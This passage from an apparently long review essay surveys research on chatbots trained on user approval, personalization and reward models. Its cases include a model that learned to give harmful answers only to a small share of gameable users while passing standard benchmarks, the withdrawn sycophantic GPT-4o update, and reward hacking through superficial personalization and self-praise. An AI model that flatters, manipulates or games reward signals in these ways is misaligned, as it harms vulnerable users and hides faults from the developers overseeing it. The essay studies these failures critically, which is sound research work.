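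Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language also missed most of the change. Scores often barely moved when every user was gameable, and the difference disappeared when only 2% were. Adding safety data improved the scores without fixing the behavior in therapy conversations. A benchmark of general prompts contains few of the cues that trigger the harmful answers, so a model can pass it and still treat a particular kind of user badly.

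### What simulated users leave open

No people took part in the experiment, and another language model judged whether the chatbot's answers were harmful. Williams and colleagues chose the 2% figure to test rare cases, not to estimate how many real users are gameable. They acknowledge that it is unrealistic for the booking tool to fail consistently and for users in the action-advice setting to have a good experience after taking the harmful action. They argue that repeated training on real people would be expensive and, in these settings, possibly unethical.

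The result is therefore strong evidence about what this kind of training can do if some users reward harmful answers and the model can recognize those users. It does not show whether real users meet those conditions.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that some do. The researchers used an automated classifier to find conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. In 1.5 million conversations, severe cases of each kind occurred less than once in a thousand. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases of all three kinds received a thumbs-up more often than average.

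The comparison is observational. People choose whether to leave a rating, the rating covers the whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. People who ask for validation may simply rate more generously. But if users disliked this kind of answer, we would expect lower ratings, and Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across subject areas.

The ratings also depended on whether users noticed the harm. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Conversations with signs of this kind of harm had much lower approval than average, while those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs had higher approval. Developers may therefore be able to use thumbs-down ratings to detect advice that goes visibly wrong, but not delusions that users still hold.

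Another of their experiments gives some reason to doubt that optimizing for human preferences always makes things worse. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite problematic answers, sampled 32 responses to each, and selected among them with a preference model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting more strongly did not change the rate of problematic answers much. This doesn't contradict the simulation, since the preference model was not trained only on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

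### Training on real reactions

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model at Meta using the hearts that people can leave on answers from the Meta AI chatbot. They first checked that hearts were associated with continued use. Each additional 10 percentage points in a new user's share of hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. But returning to a chatbot doesn't show that a user benefits from it, since someone who has become dependent on it will also return.

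A reward model trained on a million examples predicted whether an answer would get a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average prediction correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. None of those versions had been directly optimized for hearts, so the correlation might not hold for one that was.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted hearts. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a small weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and a larger one by 28%. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight. The tone became bubblier, and heavy optimization produced needless endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often leave a heart as they close a conversation, which probably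 explains why the reward model overvalued goodbyes.

This confirms with real users that approval can rise while other measures of quality fall. But the results were averages of reward model scores, so they can't show whether any particular user ended up worse off or whether the model targeted anyone.

Another Meta team was more cautious about using approval as a reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of the social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation or leave a thumbs-up, but found the data noisy. They used these predictions to help choose training examples, while the main reward came from annotators' preferences. They say that how to use such signals effectively in reinforcement learning is an open research question.

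The annotators' preferences could be over-optimized too. A reward model for user conversations scored the twelfth version above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, but one for internal test conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In a week-long test, the number of people using the chatbot hardly changed, and use per active user fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now try to keep such win rates below 65%. Because their goal was engagement, the tests can show that a version failed to keep people talking, but not that keeping them talking was bad for them.

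### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-known case of a chatbot becoming too agreeable is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of Sunday, April 27. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

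The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In the company's early assessment, user feedback probably amplified the problem and stored memories sometimes made it worse. OpenAI did not publish a comparison of models trained with and without the new signal, so how much the ratings contributed is uncertain.

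Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they were mainly concerned about its tone and style. These checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well.

This was a predictable weakness of the live comparison, and the new reward shared it. The comparison used thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and a model that has learned to win approval will look better on a test that measures approval.

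OpenAI then added sycophancy to its pre-release evaluations and said it would treat behavior problems as grounds for stopping a launch, even when metrics were good. It also planned to rely more on hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models early. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. Measuring long-term satisfaction should catch some advice that people come to regret, but a user who still believes a flattering falsehood may remain satisfied for a long time.

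OpenAI inferred the danger to individuals from the model's behavior. Neither of its statements includes a measurement of harm to particular users or a breakdown of who received the most sycophantic answers. The episode is good evidence that average approval can fail to reveal a serious fault in a deployed model. It is weaker evidence for the pattern in the 2% experiment, because the fault was visible enough for OpenAI to notice within days, and OpenAI did not report that the model had singled out vulnerable people.

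### Rewards that depend on the user

A developer can also make the reward depend on the user instead of applying one reward to everyone, so that the same answer scores differently for a nurse and an engineer. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) gave a Bradley–Terry reward model a user's profile along with the question and answer, and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to score highly on it.

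The model learned to make its answers look personalized. It mentioned the user's traits whether or not they mattered, and added notes praising its own attention to them. In one example of these faults, an engineer asked for a restaurant with healthy food near a robotics exhibition in Shanghai. The answer mentioned her Tesla, compared the restaurant's atmosphere to the precision of servo motors, and ended with a note that it had fully considered her background and diet. Mentioning a person's circumstances doesn't make an answer suit them, even though answers that do suit them often draw on those circumstances.

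Zhu and colleagues replaced the reward model with one that writes a critique before giving scores for helpfulness, personalization and naturalness. The language model then uses the critique to revise its answer, and training uses the original answers and some of the revised ones. They compared the trained model's answers with GPT-4o's, using GPT-4.1 as the judge and adjusting for length.

| Training | Win rate against GPT-4o | Average length (tokens) |
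|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 51.8% | 995 |
| Reward model that writes critiques | 59.5% | 409 |
| The same, with revised answers | 64.1% | 447 |

Training on a random half of the revised answers worked better than training on the half with the highest reward (64.1% against 57.0%). The researchers attribute this to learning from poor answers as well as good ones.

The ordinary reward model's weakness would have been hard to spot in advance. At 14 billion parameters, the two kinds of reward model ranked pairs of personalized answers almost equally well, with 78.7% and 80.6% correct. Training with the exploited reward model still improved answers on average, since the language model's win rate before reinforcement learning was only 38.5%. Reward hacking reduced this gain, and Zhu and colleagues do not report whether some users got worse answers than before. The judge may also be unreliable,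 because they found that superficial cues could fool a judging model too.

### Reward models fitted to one person

Zhu and colleagues' reward model learned from many people's profiles. A more radical approach fits all or part of a reward model to a single person's choices. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Adapts to Any* that fitting separate parameters to each user from scratch leads to overfitting, because one person supplies so few comparisons.

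A reward model that overfits a small dataset makes larger errors, and selecting for high scores exploits them. Suppose that an answer's value to the user is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that the score adds an independent, normally distributed error with variance $v$. The best-scoring of 16 answers then has an expected score of $1.77\sqrt{1+v}$ and an expected value of $1.77/\sqrt{1+v}$, both measured from the average answer. With plenty of data and $v = 0.1$, the expected score is 1.85 and the expected value is 1.68. With a tenth of the data, and so perhaps ten times the error variance, the expected score rises to 2.50 while the expected value falls to 1.25, half the score.

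Even so, the user does better than with a random answer. An error harms the user only if it consistently favors the wrong kind of answer. Suppose a user prefers the shorter of two answers 60% of the time. The probability that they choose the longer answer in three comparisons out of three is $0.4^3$, or about 6%. A reward model fitted to only those three choices could favor long answers in every later conversation. Across many such users the errors might largely cancel, but each affected user would keep getting the wrong kind of answer.

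Cai and colleagues tested the first step, that sparse data leads to poor predictions. They used data from 1,287 users in PRISM, the dataset of conversations with people in many countries, with about six conversations per user. A single reward model shared by all users predicted 64.4% of choices correctly. Six existing personalized methods scored between 61.5% and 64.4%, so none was clearly better. Their own method, which learns a shared starting point and adjusts it slightly for each user, giving extra weight to users who are hard to predict, reached 65.3%. Removing the shared starting point from one version of this method lowered its accuracy from 64.8% to 63.1%, which supports the argument about overfitting.

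They also report that accuracy for the worst-served users on PRISM fell below chance. Even with their own method, it was about 38% for the worst tenth. Much of this could be luck rather than a reward model that ranks answers backwards for some people. If the model were 65% accurate for every user and each had ten test comparisons, the worst tenth would still average about 37%. Accuracy also dropped for the worst-served of 40 people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. Each had well over a thousand test comparisons, so luck is a much less likely explanation there.

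The second step, from poor predictions to exploitation, seems to be untested. Cai and colleagues measured how well reward models rank existing answers, without optimizing a language model against them. Zhu and colleagues did optimize one, but against a shared reward model. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to get worse if each user has a separately trained model, though they did not test this. Their reasoning is plausible, because a gameable user's ratings would train that user's model directly, and the model would not need to identify gameable users.

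Most people leave too little feedback to train a model on their ratings alone. In Han and colleagues' data, about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart. At that rate, someone who gets 20 answers a day would leave one roughly every 50 days. A developer who wanted to train a model for that person would have to use other people's ratings or more frequent signs of approval, such as continued use, which a dependent user provides every day.

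## Adapting answers to a user's profile and history

A chatbot can adapt to a user who never rates its answers. Developers commonly store facts about the user, or summaries of past conversations, and add them to the model's input with each new question. The model's parameters stay the same and nobody measures or maximizes the user's approval, so this kind of personalization has no equivalent of raising a dose. If a profile makes answers worse, the harm comes from how the trained model uses the information.

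Tests of profiles and memories are therefore only indirect evidence about proxies that harm individuals. They can show whether information about users shifts answers toward what those users would like to hear, but not what would happen if a developer optimized for one user's score. Such shifts matter because the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on user approval could flatter 2% of its users only by recognizing them.

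### Siding with users who are in the wrong

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 US college students use a chatbot built on GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks. The researchers then gave five models ten stories adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In every story, the forum had decided that the person did behave badly. Each model answered with no information about the students, with a student's past chats, and with a profile distilled from those chats. An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not even suggest that the user had done something wrong.

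| Model | Sycophantic answers, no information | Change with past chats (points) | Change with a profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

Gemini 2.5 Pro sided with the user in 30% of its answers without a profile and in about 75% with one. Neither a profile nor a history significantly changed GPT-5.1's rate, so personalization does not always make a model side with the user more often.

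The changes are regression estimates for a reference group of only eight of the 38 students, those who were neither men nor liberal. The estimates for the other students did not differ significantly, but the sample is too small to rule out sizable differences.

Knowledge of the user may not be the main cause of the added sycophancy. Unrelated chats containing nothing about the student raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 in GPT-4.1 Mini. The profile also came with an instruction to personalize, and Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions matter more than the information in the profile. In the two models they checked, how accurately the model could guess a student's personality made no significant difference to sycophancy.

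A larger experiment suggests a greater role for the information in the profile. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used 3,298 messages written for invented users, each designed to draw the model into agreeing with a claim. Before the message, they placed a one-paragraph profile of the user it was written for (matched), a profile of a different user (mismatched), or no profile. They counted only inappropriate agreement, meaning a failure to challenge a claim that needed correction.

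Across 14 models, a profile that matched the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points. The rate rose in every model, by between 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile that didn't match the message made little difference.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested long conversations. Without any profile, personal conversations raised the rate by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when they came from a different user. A long conversation about maths, science and coding lowered it by 1.5 points. When about 32,000 tokens of conversation separated a matched profile from the message, the total increase was only 2.4 to 3.5 points. A profile that a developer inserts just before each question may therefore have more influence than the same facts mentioned much earlier in the conversation.

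Some of the extra agreement may be reasonable. A profile that fits a message can make the user's claims about their own life more believable, but the researchers had fixed their assessment of each claim in advance.

It is also unclear how much of the tendency comes from earlier training on human preferences. In three preference datasets, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people chose the more agreeable of two answers only 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. The margin was often largest where agreement was appropriate. These datasets are weak evidence that people taught models to flatter, though a model could still learn from them that people usually prefer agreeable answers.

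### Warmth and factual accuracy

A sympathetic answer can still tell someone they are wrong. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) tried to measure sympathy and willingness to disagree separately. They had GPT-4o write 500 short descriptions of people with random ages, incomes and personality traits. Nine models then answered questions with and without one of these descriptions, and GPT-4o-mini compared the two answers. A result of 50% means the description made no difference.

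| The personalized answer ... | Personal advice | Disputes from the Reddit forum |
|---|---|---|
| Was more emotionally validating | 65.8% | 63.8% |
| Used softer, less directive wording | 70.0% | 68.3% |
| Accepted the user's framing more | 26.8% | 50.9% |
| Held the user more responsible | Not tested | 50.3% |

In the disputes, personalized answers were warmer but just as likely to hold the user responsible. This seems to conflict with the large increases that Jain and colleagues found on stories from the same forum. However, Kelley and Riedl's descriptions were unrelated to the dispute, and the models received no instruction to use them. Their result is closer to the one for mismatched profiles, which also had little effect.

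Kelley and Riedl also used 999 exam questions in law and philosophy to test whether models would give up a correct answer. When the user declared a strong belief in a wrong option, accuracy fell by an average of 14 points in philosophy and 15 in law. Adding a description of the user barely changed these drops, which became 15 and 16 points. Descriptions did not systematically make models more likely to adopt the user's wrong answer, and on the law questions Mistral Small 3.2 adopted it less often with a description (57.2%) than without one (67.8%).

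In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave three models a user profile that was irrelevant to the answer. They then tested the models on questions from three standard tests of maths, common sense and general knowledge, rewritten in a conversational style. Accuracy fell by up to 4.3%. That loss matters to someone who relies on the answers, but it is small compared with the changes in tone and agreement.

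Personalization may work differently in debates. When a user strongly agreed or disagreed with a position the model had taken, Kelley and Riedl's judge rated the personalized reply as more open to the user's view 70.4% of the time. In a check with one model, a passage about Washington, DC, about as long as the descriptions, had no such effect. But the judge's instructions defined openness by features such as hedging, questions and less confident wording. A model can hedge more without changing its position, so this result is mainly about tone.

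In ten-round debates between two copies of a Qwen model, knowing the opponent's personal details did not make the model give up its position significantly more often. When the opponent argued from personal experience and feelings, the model gave up its position more often and became more willing to endorse what an invented user wanted immediately over that user's long-term goal. The arguments themselves had changed in these conversations, so the result could be due to the arguments being more moving rather than to personalization.

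### Useful options that disappear

Agreement isn't the only way a profile can harm a user. It can also remove options that the user would have wanted to hear about. Wang and colleagues tested this with 100 open-ended requests for advice and 50 user profiles. For each request, they pooled the options from all the answers, and had a language model judge which of them would be useful to each user. They then measured

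$$\text{useful-item recall} = \frac{\text{useful options in the answer}}{\text{all useful options for that user}}.$$

| Information given to the model | Average recall over 13 models |
|---|---|
| None | 81.3% |
| Memories of past conversations | 55.0% |
| Profile | 43.5% |
| Both | 39.6% |

Recall fell with a profile in every model. The drop was largest in GPT-5.4, from 87.4% to 34.2%.

This is a large change in what users see, but not necessarily a large harm, because recall gives a minor suggestion the same weight as the best one. In one example, all 13 options for a request counted as useful to all five users, so an answer that gave only the best five would have a recall of just 38%. When people rated the answers' usefulness from 1 to 5, the average was 4.6 with no information about the user, 4.5 with a profile and 4.3 with a profile and memories. Those ratings are not conclusive either,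 since readers may not notice that an option is missing.

For each of 20 users, Wang and colleagues also compared the number of options offered with and without a profile on two requests. The profile reduced the number in 33 of the 40 cases. A teenage musician got 13% as many options with a profile as without one, and the owner of a martial-arts studio got 20% as many.

The individual figures are noisy. In the example with five users, answers to the same request without a profile contained five to nine options. One user got six options with a profile and five without, but comparing the six with another of the unpersonalized answers would have shown a decrease.

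The options that disappeared varied with the user's age, gender and health. When asked about common kinds of extra income, models steered users aged 22 or younger toward online surveys and other small digital jobs. They were more likely to suggest work such as selling crafts and freelance photography to women, and less likely to mention higher-level career options to them. Models were also less likely to suggest consulting and other better-paid work to people in poor physical health.

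This pattern is worrying because a user in one of these groups could miss a good opportunity without any sign that the answer was incomplete. But the analysis covers a single question with 42 possible options, so for each attribute about two differences could pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. It also compares how often each group got an option without considering whether the option suited them. For example, leaving out consulting may be sensible for a teenager with no experience but unfair to an experienced professional who is ill.

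### Five days of personalized relationship advice

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) measured effects on people, whereas the studies described so far measured answers, mostly to invented users. Researchers at Google DeepMind randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots and asked them to talk to it about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One chatbot knew nothing about the user, one had summaries of the earlier conversations, and one had a profile based on a long survey. The analysis covers the 992 people who completed the study and passed at least one attention check.

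Participants noticed the personalization, but it changed few of the things the researchers had worried about. Over the five days, all three groups came to feel closer to the chatbot and to find it more useful and competent, by about the same amount. Personalization made no significant difference to how creepy people found the chatbot or how much they regretted their disclosures and decisions. In a separate task where the chatbot suggested unusual uses for a household object, the groups accepted about the same number of impossible suggestions.

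Some differences did appear:

- People whose chatbot had memories accepted more of the plausible suggestions in that task.
- The number of personal details in their messages also grew faster from day to day, although they did not describe their conversations as more intimate.
- After the study, both personalized groups were less inclined than the control group to say that asking chatbots for advice is acceptable.
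- Those whose chatbot had a survey profile were more comfortable asking human experts for advice than the control group.

Only the last of these was a planned comparison that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. It also counts in favor of personalization, because the control and memory groups had become less comfortable turning to other people for advice, while the survey group had not.

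Both personalized groups were less willing to take the chatbot's advice after the first session. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may dislike a chatbot that seems to know them too soon, but that cannot easily explain the result in the memory group, whose chatbot had no memories yet. They also note that the instructions to personalize were already in place and may have changed the advice.

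The study is good evidence that five days of this kind of personalization does not have large average effects on closeness or reliance, but much weaker evidence that nobody was harmed. The researchers planned for a sample large enough to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. But if personalization made 2% of users feel closer to the chatbot by two standard deviations and had no effect on anyone else, the average would rise by only 0.04 standard deviations. The study also did not measure how participants' relationships went afterwards.

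### When a profile makes answers safer

Withholding information about a user from a model can also be dangerous. A reassuring answer may help one student who complains about school but endanger another who is already in crisis. *CASTLE* (Jia, Lan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 92,908 such scenarios in Chinese and English. Each combines a question with an invented student's age, personality, emotional state and other attributes. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated each answer from 1 to 5 on sensitivity to risk, empathy, and fit with the student, and the safety score was the average of the three ratings.

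Without a profile, each of the 18 models averaged below 2.5. With one, scores for the models that the researchers compared rose in all 15 areas of risk and passed 3 in several. These areas included academic pressure, cheating and emotional dependence on AI. In a smaller test on 500 scenarios, simply stating whether the student had recently succeeded or failed at something raised the average score from 2.18 to 3.90.

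Part of this improvement comes from how answers are scored. One third of the score is for fitting the answer to the student, which a model can hardly do if it knows nothing about them. Better fit can raise the average by at most $(5-1)/3 = 1.33$ points. Qwen2.5-32B gained 1.14 points from the profiles, so better fit alone could account for its whole gain. QwQ-32B gained 2.06, so at least 0.73 points must have come from greater empathy or sensitivity to risk.

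We can't tell from the average which of the two improved, and empathy is an ambiguous sign of safety. Kelley and Riedl treat greater emotional validation as a possible sign of sycophancy, while Jia and colleagues count recognizing a student's feelings as protective, and both can be right about different students. Profiles may still have helped models detect danger, since a question about skipping class may look harmless without a profile showing that the student is depressed.

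In Kelley and Riedl's advice test, models also usually challenged the user's framing more when they had the user's profile. For example, a model that knows someone is anxious can suggest that the real problem is anxiety rather than the decision they ask about. The judge assessed only whether an answer challenged the framing, not whether the challenge was correct.

People may welcome personal details in an answer even when those details seem irrelevant. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a retired police officer asked how two measures of national income differ, and Claude Haiku 4.5 compared them to crime statistics. The researchers counted this as a fault. Yet people rated answers to questions of this kind as more useful on average when the model had a profile (3.4 out of 5) or memories (3.8) than when it had neither (3.1).

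### Averages and single users

A profile can affect answers in opposite ways for different users, so the effects can cancel out in an average. Wang and colleagues asked models to assess thinkers whom a user's profile praised or dismissed. One user favored pragmatism and disliked German idealism, and GPT-5.4 gave that user an unflattering account of Hegel. When the researchers reversed the preferences in the profiles, the slant reversed in 94.8% of the answers. If half of all users liked Hegel and half did not, the answers could look balanced overall even though every user got a slanted one.

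User ratings might not reveal the problem. On Wang and colleagues' scale for resistance to sycophancy, the average score fell from 86.9% without a profile to 30.9% with one, but raters found the answers written with a profile slightly more useful (4.1 against 3.9). These raters were not the users in the profiles, who might have liked the slant even more.

Jain and colleagues found a milder version with real people. Students rated how closely a model's explanations of political issues reflected their own views. Giving the model a student's past chats had no significant effect on the average rating. But the better the model could infer a student's politics from the chats, the more the student felt that its explanations matched their views. Ratings were about a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point scale when the model could infer a student's politics very well than when it could not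 infer them at all.

Kelley and Riedl's results also depended on the user. They had a model rate, from 1 to 5, how much each invented person would want validation. In the debates, each extra point multiplied by about 1.8 the odds that the personalized reply would be the more open one. This is a small step toward the selective flattery that Williams and colleagues produced by training, but it occurred without training on those users. It isn't evidence of harm by itself, because someone who prefers a gentler tone may be better off with one.

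However, sycophancy usually affected more than a few users. Wang and colleagues took 1,000 questions that had produced sycophantic answers and tried each with 20 sets of personal information. For 57.8% of the questions, at least three quarters of the profiles produced sycophancy, and for only 5.5% did a quarter or fewer. The sample probably overrepresents questions that affect nearly everyone, because they are more likely to produce a sycophantic answer and be selected than questions that affect one user in twenty. Failures limited to a few users could therefore be more common than 5.5%.

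Of these studies, only Wang and colleagues' gives results for named cases, and its users are profiles rather than people. The main results of the others are averages over users, sometimes broken down by model, topic or type of person. Each participant in the DeepMind experiment used only one kind of chatbot, so, as in a drug trial, the results can't show how the same person would have responded to another kind.

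Jain and colleagues' design comes closest to measuring the effect on a real individual. Each model gave 30 answers with each student's profile, three for each of the ten stories, and its answers to the same stories without a profile provide the comparison. Thirty answers are enough to estimate a student's rate of sycophantic answers with a standard error of at most about 9 percentage points. That is precise enough to tell whether an average increase of 45 points came from similar changes for everyone or much larger ones for some. The design would still not measure what a student did after getting such answers.

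Some users may need protection whether or not the model has a profile of them. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested models without giving them any personal information, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from people who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, compared with 14.0% of messages from people who seemed most open to it. The grader considered openness when judging whether agreement was appropriate, which may have widened the gap. But if the gap is real, chatbots are least likely to challenge false beliefs held by the people who most need help questioning them, and deleting those people's profiles would not change that.

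## Whether reward models are valid for every group

If a reward model scores answers less accurately for one group of people, a chatbot trained with it could give that group worse answers, even if the chatbot has no information about its users. Several studies have found differences in how reward models treat groups, but the studies measure different things, and only some of these differences can make anyone's answers worse.

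### Score gaps, ranking gaps and optimization gaps

A *score gap* is a difference between groups in the average score a reward model gives their answers. A *ranking gap* is a difference between groups in how often the model correctly ranks two answers to the same prompt, so that it has subgroup validity for one group and less, or none, for another. An *optimization gap* appears when a developer selects or trains for reward and the results improve for one group but improve less, or get worse, for another.

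A score gap between groups that depends only on their prompts has no effect on best-of-n, because adding the same constant to every answer to a prompt doesn't change which answer scores highest. The gap does matter if different groups' prompts compete for places in a pool of training data, or if the developer samples until an answer reaches a fixed score.

A reward model that ranks answers less accurately for some users will pick the worse answer for them more often. In a hypothetical example, a reward model ranks 75% of answer pairs correctly for 90% of users and 45% for the other 10%. Each user gets the higher-scoring of two answers whose quality differs by 0.2. The better answer is therefore 0.1 above the average quality of a random pick, and the worse answer is 0.1 below it.

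| Users | Pairs ranked correctly | Average change in quality from selection |
|---|---|---|
| Majority (90%) | 75% | +0.050 |
| Minority (10%) | 45% | −0.010 |
| All | 72% | +0.044 |

The developer sees an accuracy of 72% and a clear improvement in quality, while members of the minority get the worse answer 55% of the time.

A group can still benefit when the reward model is less accurate for it. At 55% accuracy, the minority would gain 0.01 over random choice, much less than the majority gains. Even at 45%, a group can be better off if the mistakes fall on pairs of nearly equal answers. If the answers differ by 0.4 in the pairs the reward model gets right and by 0.1 in those it gets wrong, the minority gains about 0.06.

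*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) measures unfairness by how much predicted preference probabilities differ between groups. Those probabilities depend only on the difference between two scores, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change them. Other work compares the scores themselves between groups.

### Academic fields as groups

Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, wanted to compare groups that ask different questions. They treated eight academic fields, including physics, economics and computer science, as occupational groups and collected 2,000 papers from each. Each prompt was a request to write an abstract for a given paper title, and the answer was the paper's real abstract. The researchers reasoned that a fair reward model should give each field the same average score, since experts had written all the abstracts.

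For each of the eight reward models, average scores differed significantly between at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields. With 16,000 abstracts, even small differences are statistically significant, so their size is more informative. The published test statistics imply that a paper's field accounted for about 3% of the variance in scores for one reward model and 18% for another, with the other six in between.

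This design can detect a score gap but not a ranking gap, because it has only one answer to each prompt. A reward model could give lower scores to every economics abstract and still correctly rank any two abstracts for the same paper. The score gap is also not necessarily a fault, because Bradley–Terry training does not determine the constant added to all of a prompt's scores, and abstracts in some fields may be clearer to a general reader.

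Song and colleagues also conclude that the best reward models are the fairest, but their measure of fairness depends on the arbitrary zero point of the scores. The measure is the largest difference between two fields' average scores, divided by the reward model's overall average. If two fields average 1 and 2, the difference is 67% of the overall average, but adding 10 to every score reduces it to 9%. One reward model got −112%, evidently because its average score was negative. Nemotron-4-340B, which led the leaderboard the researchers used, looks fair on this measure at 12%. Yet a paper's field accounted for about 16% of the variance in Nemotron's scores, a larger share than for six of the other seven reward models.

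### Whose opinions reward models match

Political and moral questions may have no correct ranking of answers, and a reward model can favor the answers that one group prefers. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven openly available reward models on 493 multiple-choice questions from surveys of Americans. For each question, Elle used the models to score every option, converted the scores into shares that add up to 1, and compared these with the share of each demographic group that chose each option. The resulting measure of alignment runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match.

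How closely a reward model matched people in general depended mostly on the model. On a second dataset, PRISM, alignment with all respondents ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. But the groups that the models matched best were largely the same. On the survey questions, the models' rankings of the groups had an average correlation of 0.67. The correlation was highest for income groups (0.91) and close to zero for US citizenship (0.05). The models tended to match Southerners with less formal education best, and matched some religious groups and people with more extreme political views less well.

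A close match doesn't establish that a reward model reflects a group's opinions. If its scores barely differ between options, the shares are almost equal and will match any evenly divided group. Matching shares also don't guarantee that a group's views are fairly represented after selection. If a group splits 51 to 49 and the reward model's shares are the same, alignment is perfect, but best-of-n favors the majority's answer whenever both answers are available.

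Elle argues that the consistent order of the groups matters because reward models with the same preference rankings will produce the same trained language model. This confuses the ranking of groups with the ranking of answers. Two reward models can both match Southerners best and still rank the answers to many questions differently. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the differences between scores, so even reward models that rank all answers identically can produce different language models.

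Elle measured accuracy by group with BBQ, a test of social stereotypes. A typical item describes two people from different groups and asks which of them did something. The possible answers are the person who fits a stereotype, the other person, and "unknown". In some items the description gives the answer, and in others "unknown" is correct. The reward models differed greatly in overall accuracy, and one of them, Beaver, never preferred "unknown". But they were all less accurate on questions about disabled people than on those about some other groups, such as women and Hispanic people.

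This ranking gap concerns the people a question describes, not the people who ask it. A disabled user who wants a recipe may get as good an answer as anyone else, while any user who asks about a disabled person could get a stereotyped one. Elle collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, so newer reward models may do better. Elle also did not train a language model on any of the reward models.

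### African American Language

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing ranking accuracy for a group of users. They took 1,843 items from RewardBench, a standard test in which each prompt has a better and a worse answer. They used rules to translate the prompts and answers into African American Language, the variety of English spoken by many Black Americans.

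All 17 reward models they tested ranked fewer pairs correctly after the translation. Accuracy fell by 1 to 7 percentage points, with an average of 4, and 12 of the 17 drops were statistically significant. In one item, a user asks for their partner's phone PIN. One reward model preferred a refusal when the question was in mainstream English, but preferred an answer that gave a PIN when the question was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

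On this evidence, selection would benefit speakers of the dialect less but would not harm them on average. The lowest accuracy after translation was about 64%, well above the 50% expected from guessing. With 1,843 items, the standard error of each accuracy figure is only about one percentage point, so the sample size is not a serious problem.

A bigger worry is that awkward translation could explain some of the apparent bias against the dialect. Speakers of the dialect rated the grammatical rules as highly accurate, but other raters gave the accompanying changes in spelling and pronunciation only 3.0 out of 5 for naturalness. Mire and colleagues found that all 17 reward models scored mainstream answers higher than their machine translations into African American Language. On 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, however, nine of the 17 scored the African American Language version significantly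 higher. These texts had no prompts, which may have affected their scores.

*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) also found no uniform penalty. Reward models gave higher scores to isolated words and word fragments found only in the dialect than to those found only in standard American English. They did penalize the dialect in complete reasoning problems, but the size of the penalty depended on the reward model and the task. A developer therefore can't correct for dialect by adding the same number of points to every answer written in it.

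### The same answer under a different prompt

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, researchers at Meta measured how a reward model's score for an answer changes when only the race or gender in the prompt changes. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed in a word such as "black" or "white", and used the 1,737 pairs they judged should get the same answer, such as requests for cooking instructions. A small language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the reward model, Skywork, scored each answer under both prompts. The researchers left out answers whose mentions of race or gender would have to change to fit the other prompt, so the scored text was identical both times.

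The table shows how much higher, on average, an answer scored under the white or male prompt than under the black or female one.

| Difference between prompts | Answers written for the white or male prompt | Answers written for the black or female prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Race | +0.331 | +0.153 |
| Gender | +0.379 | +0.088 |

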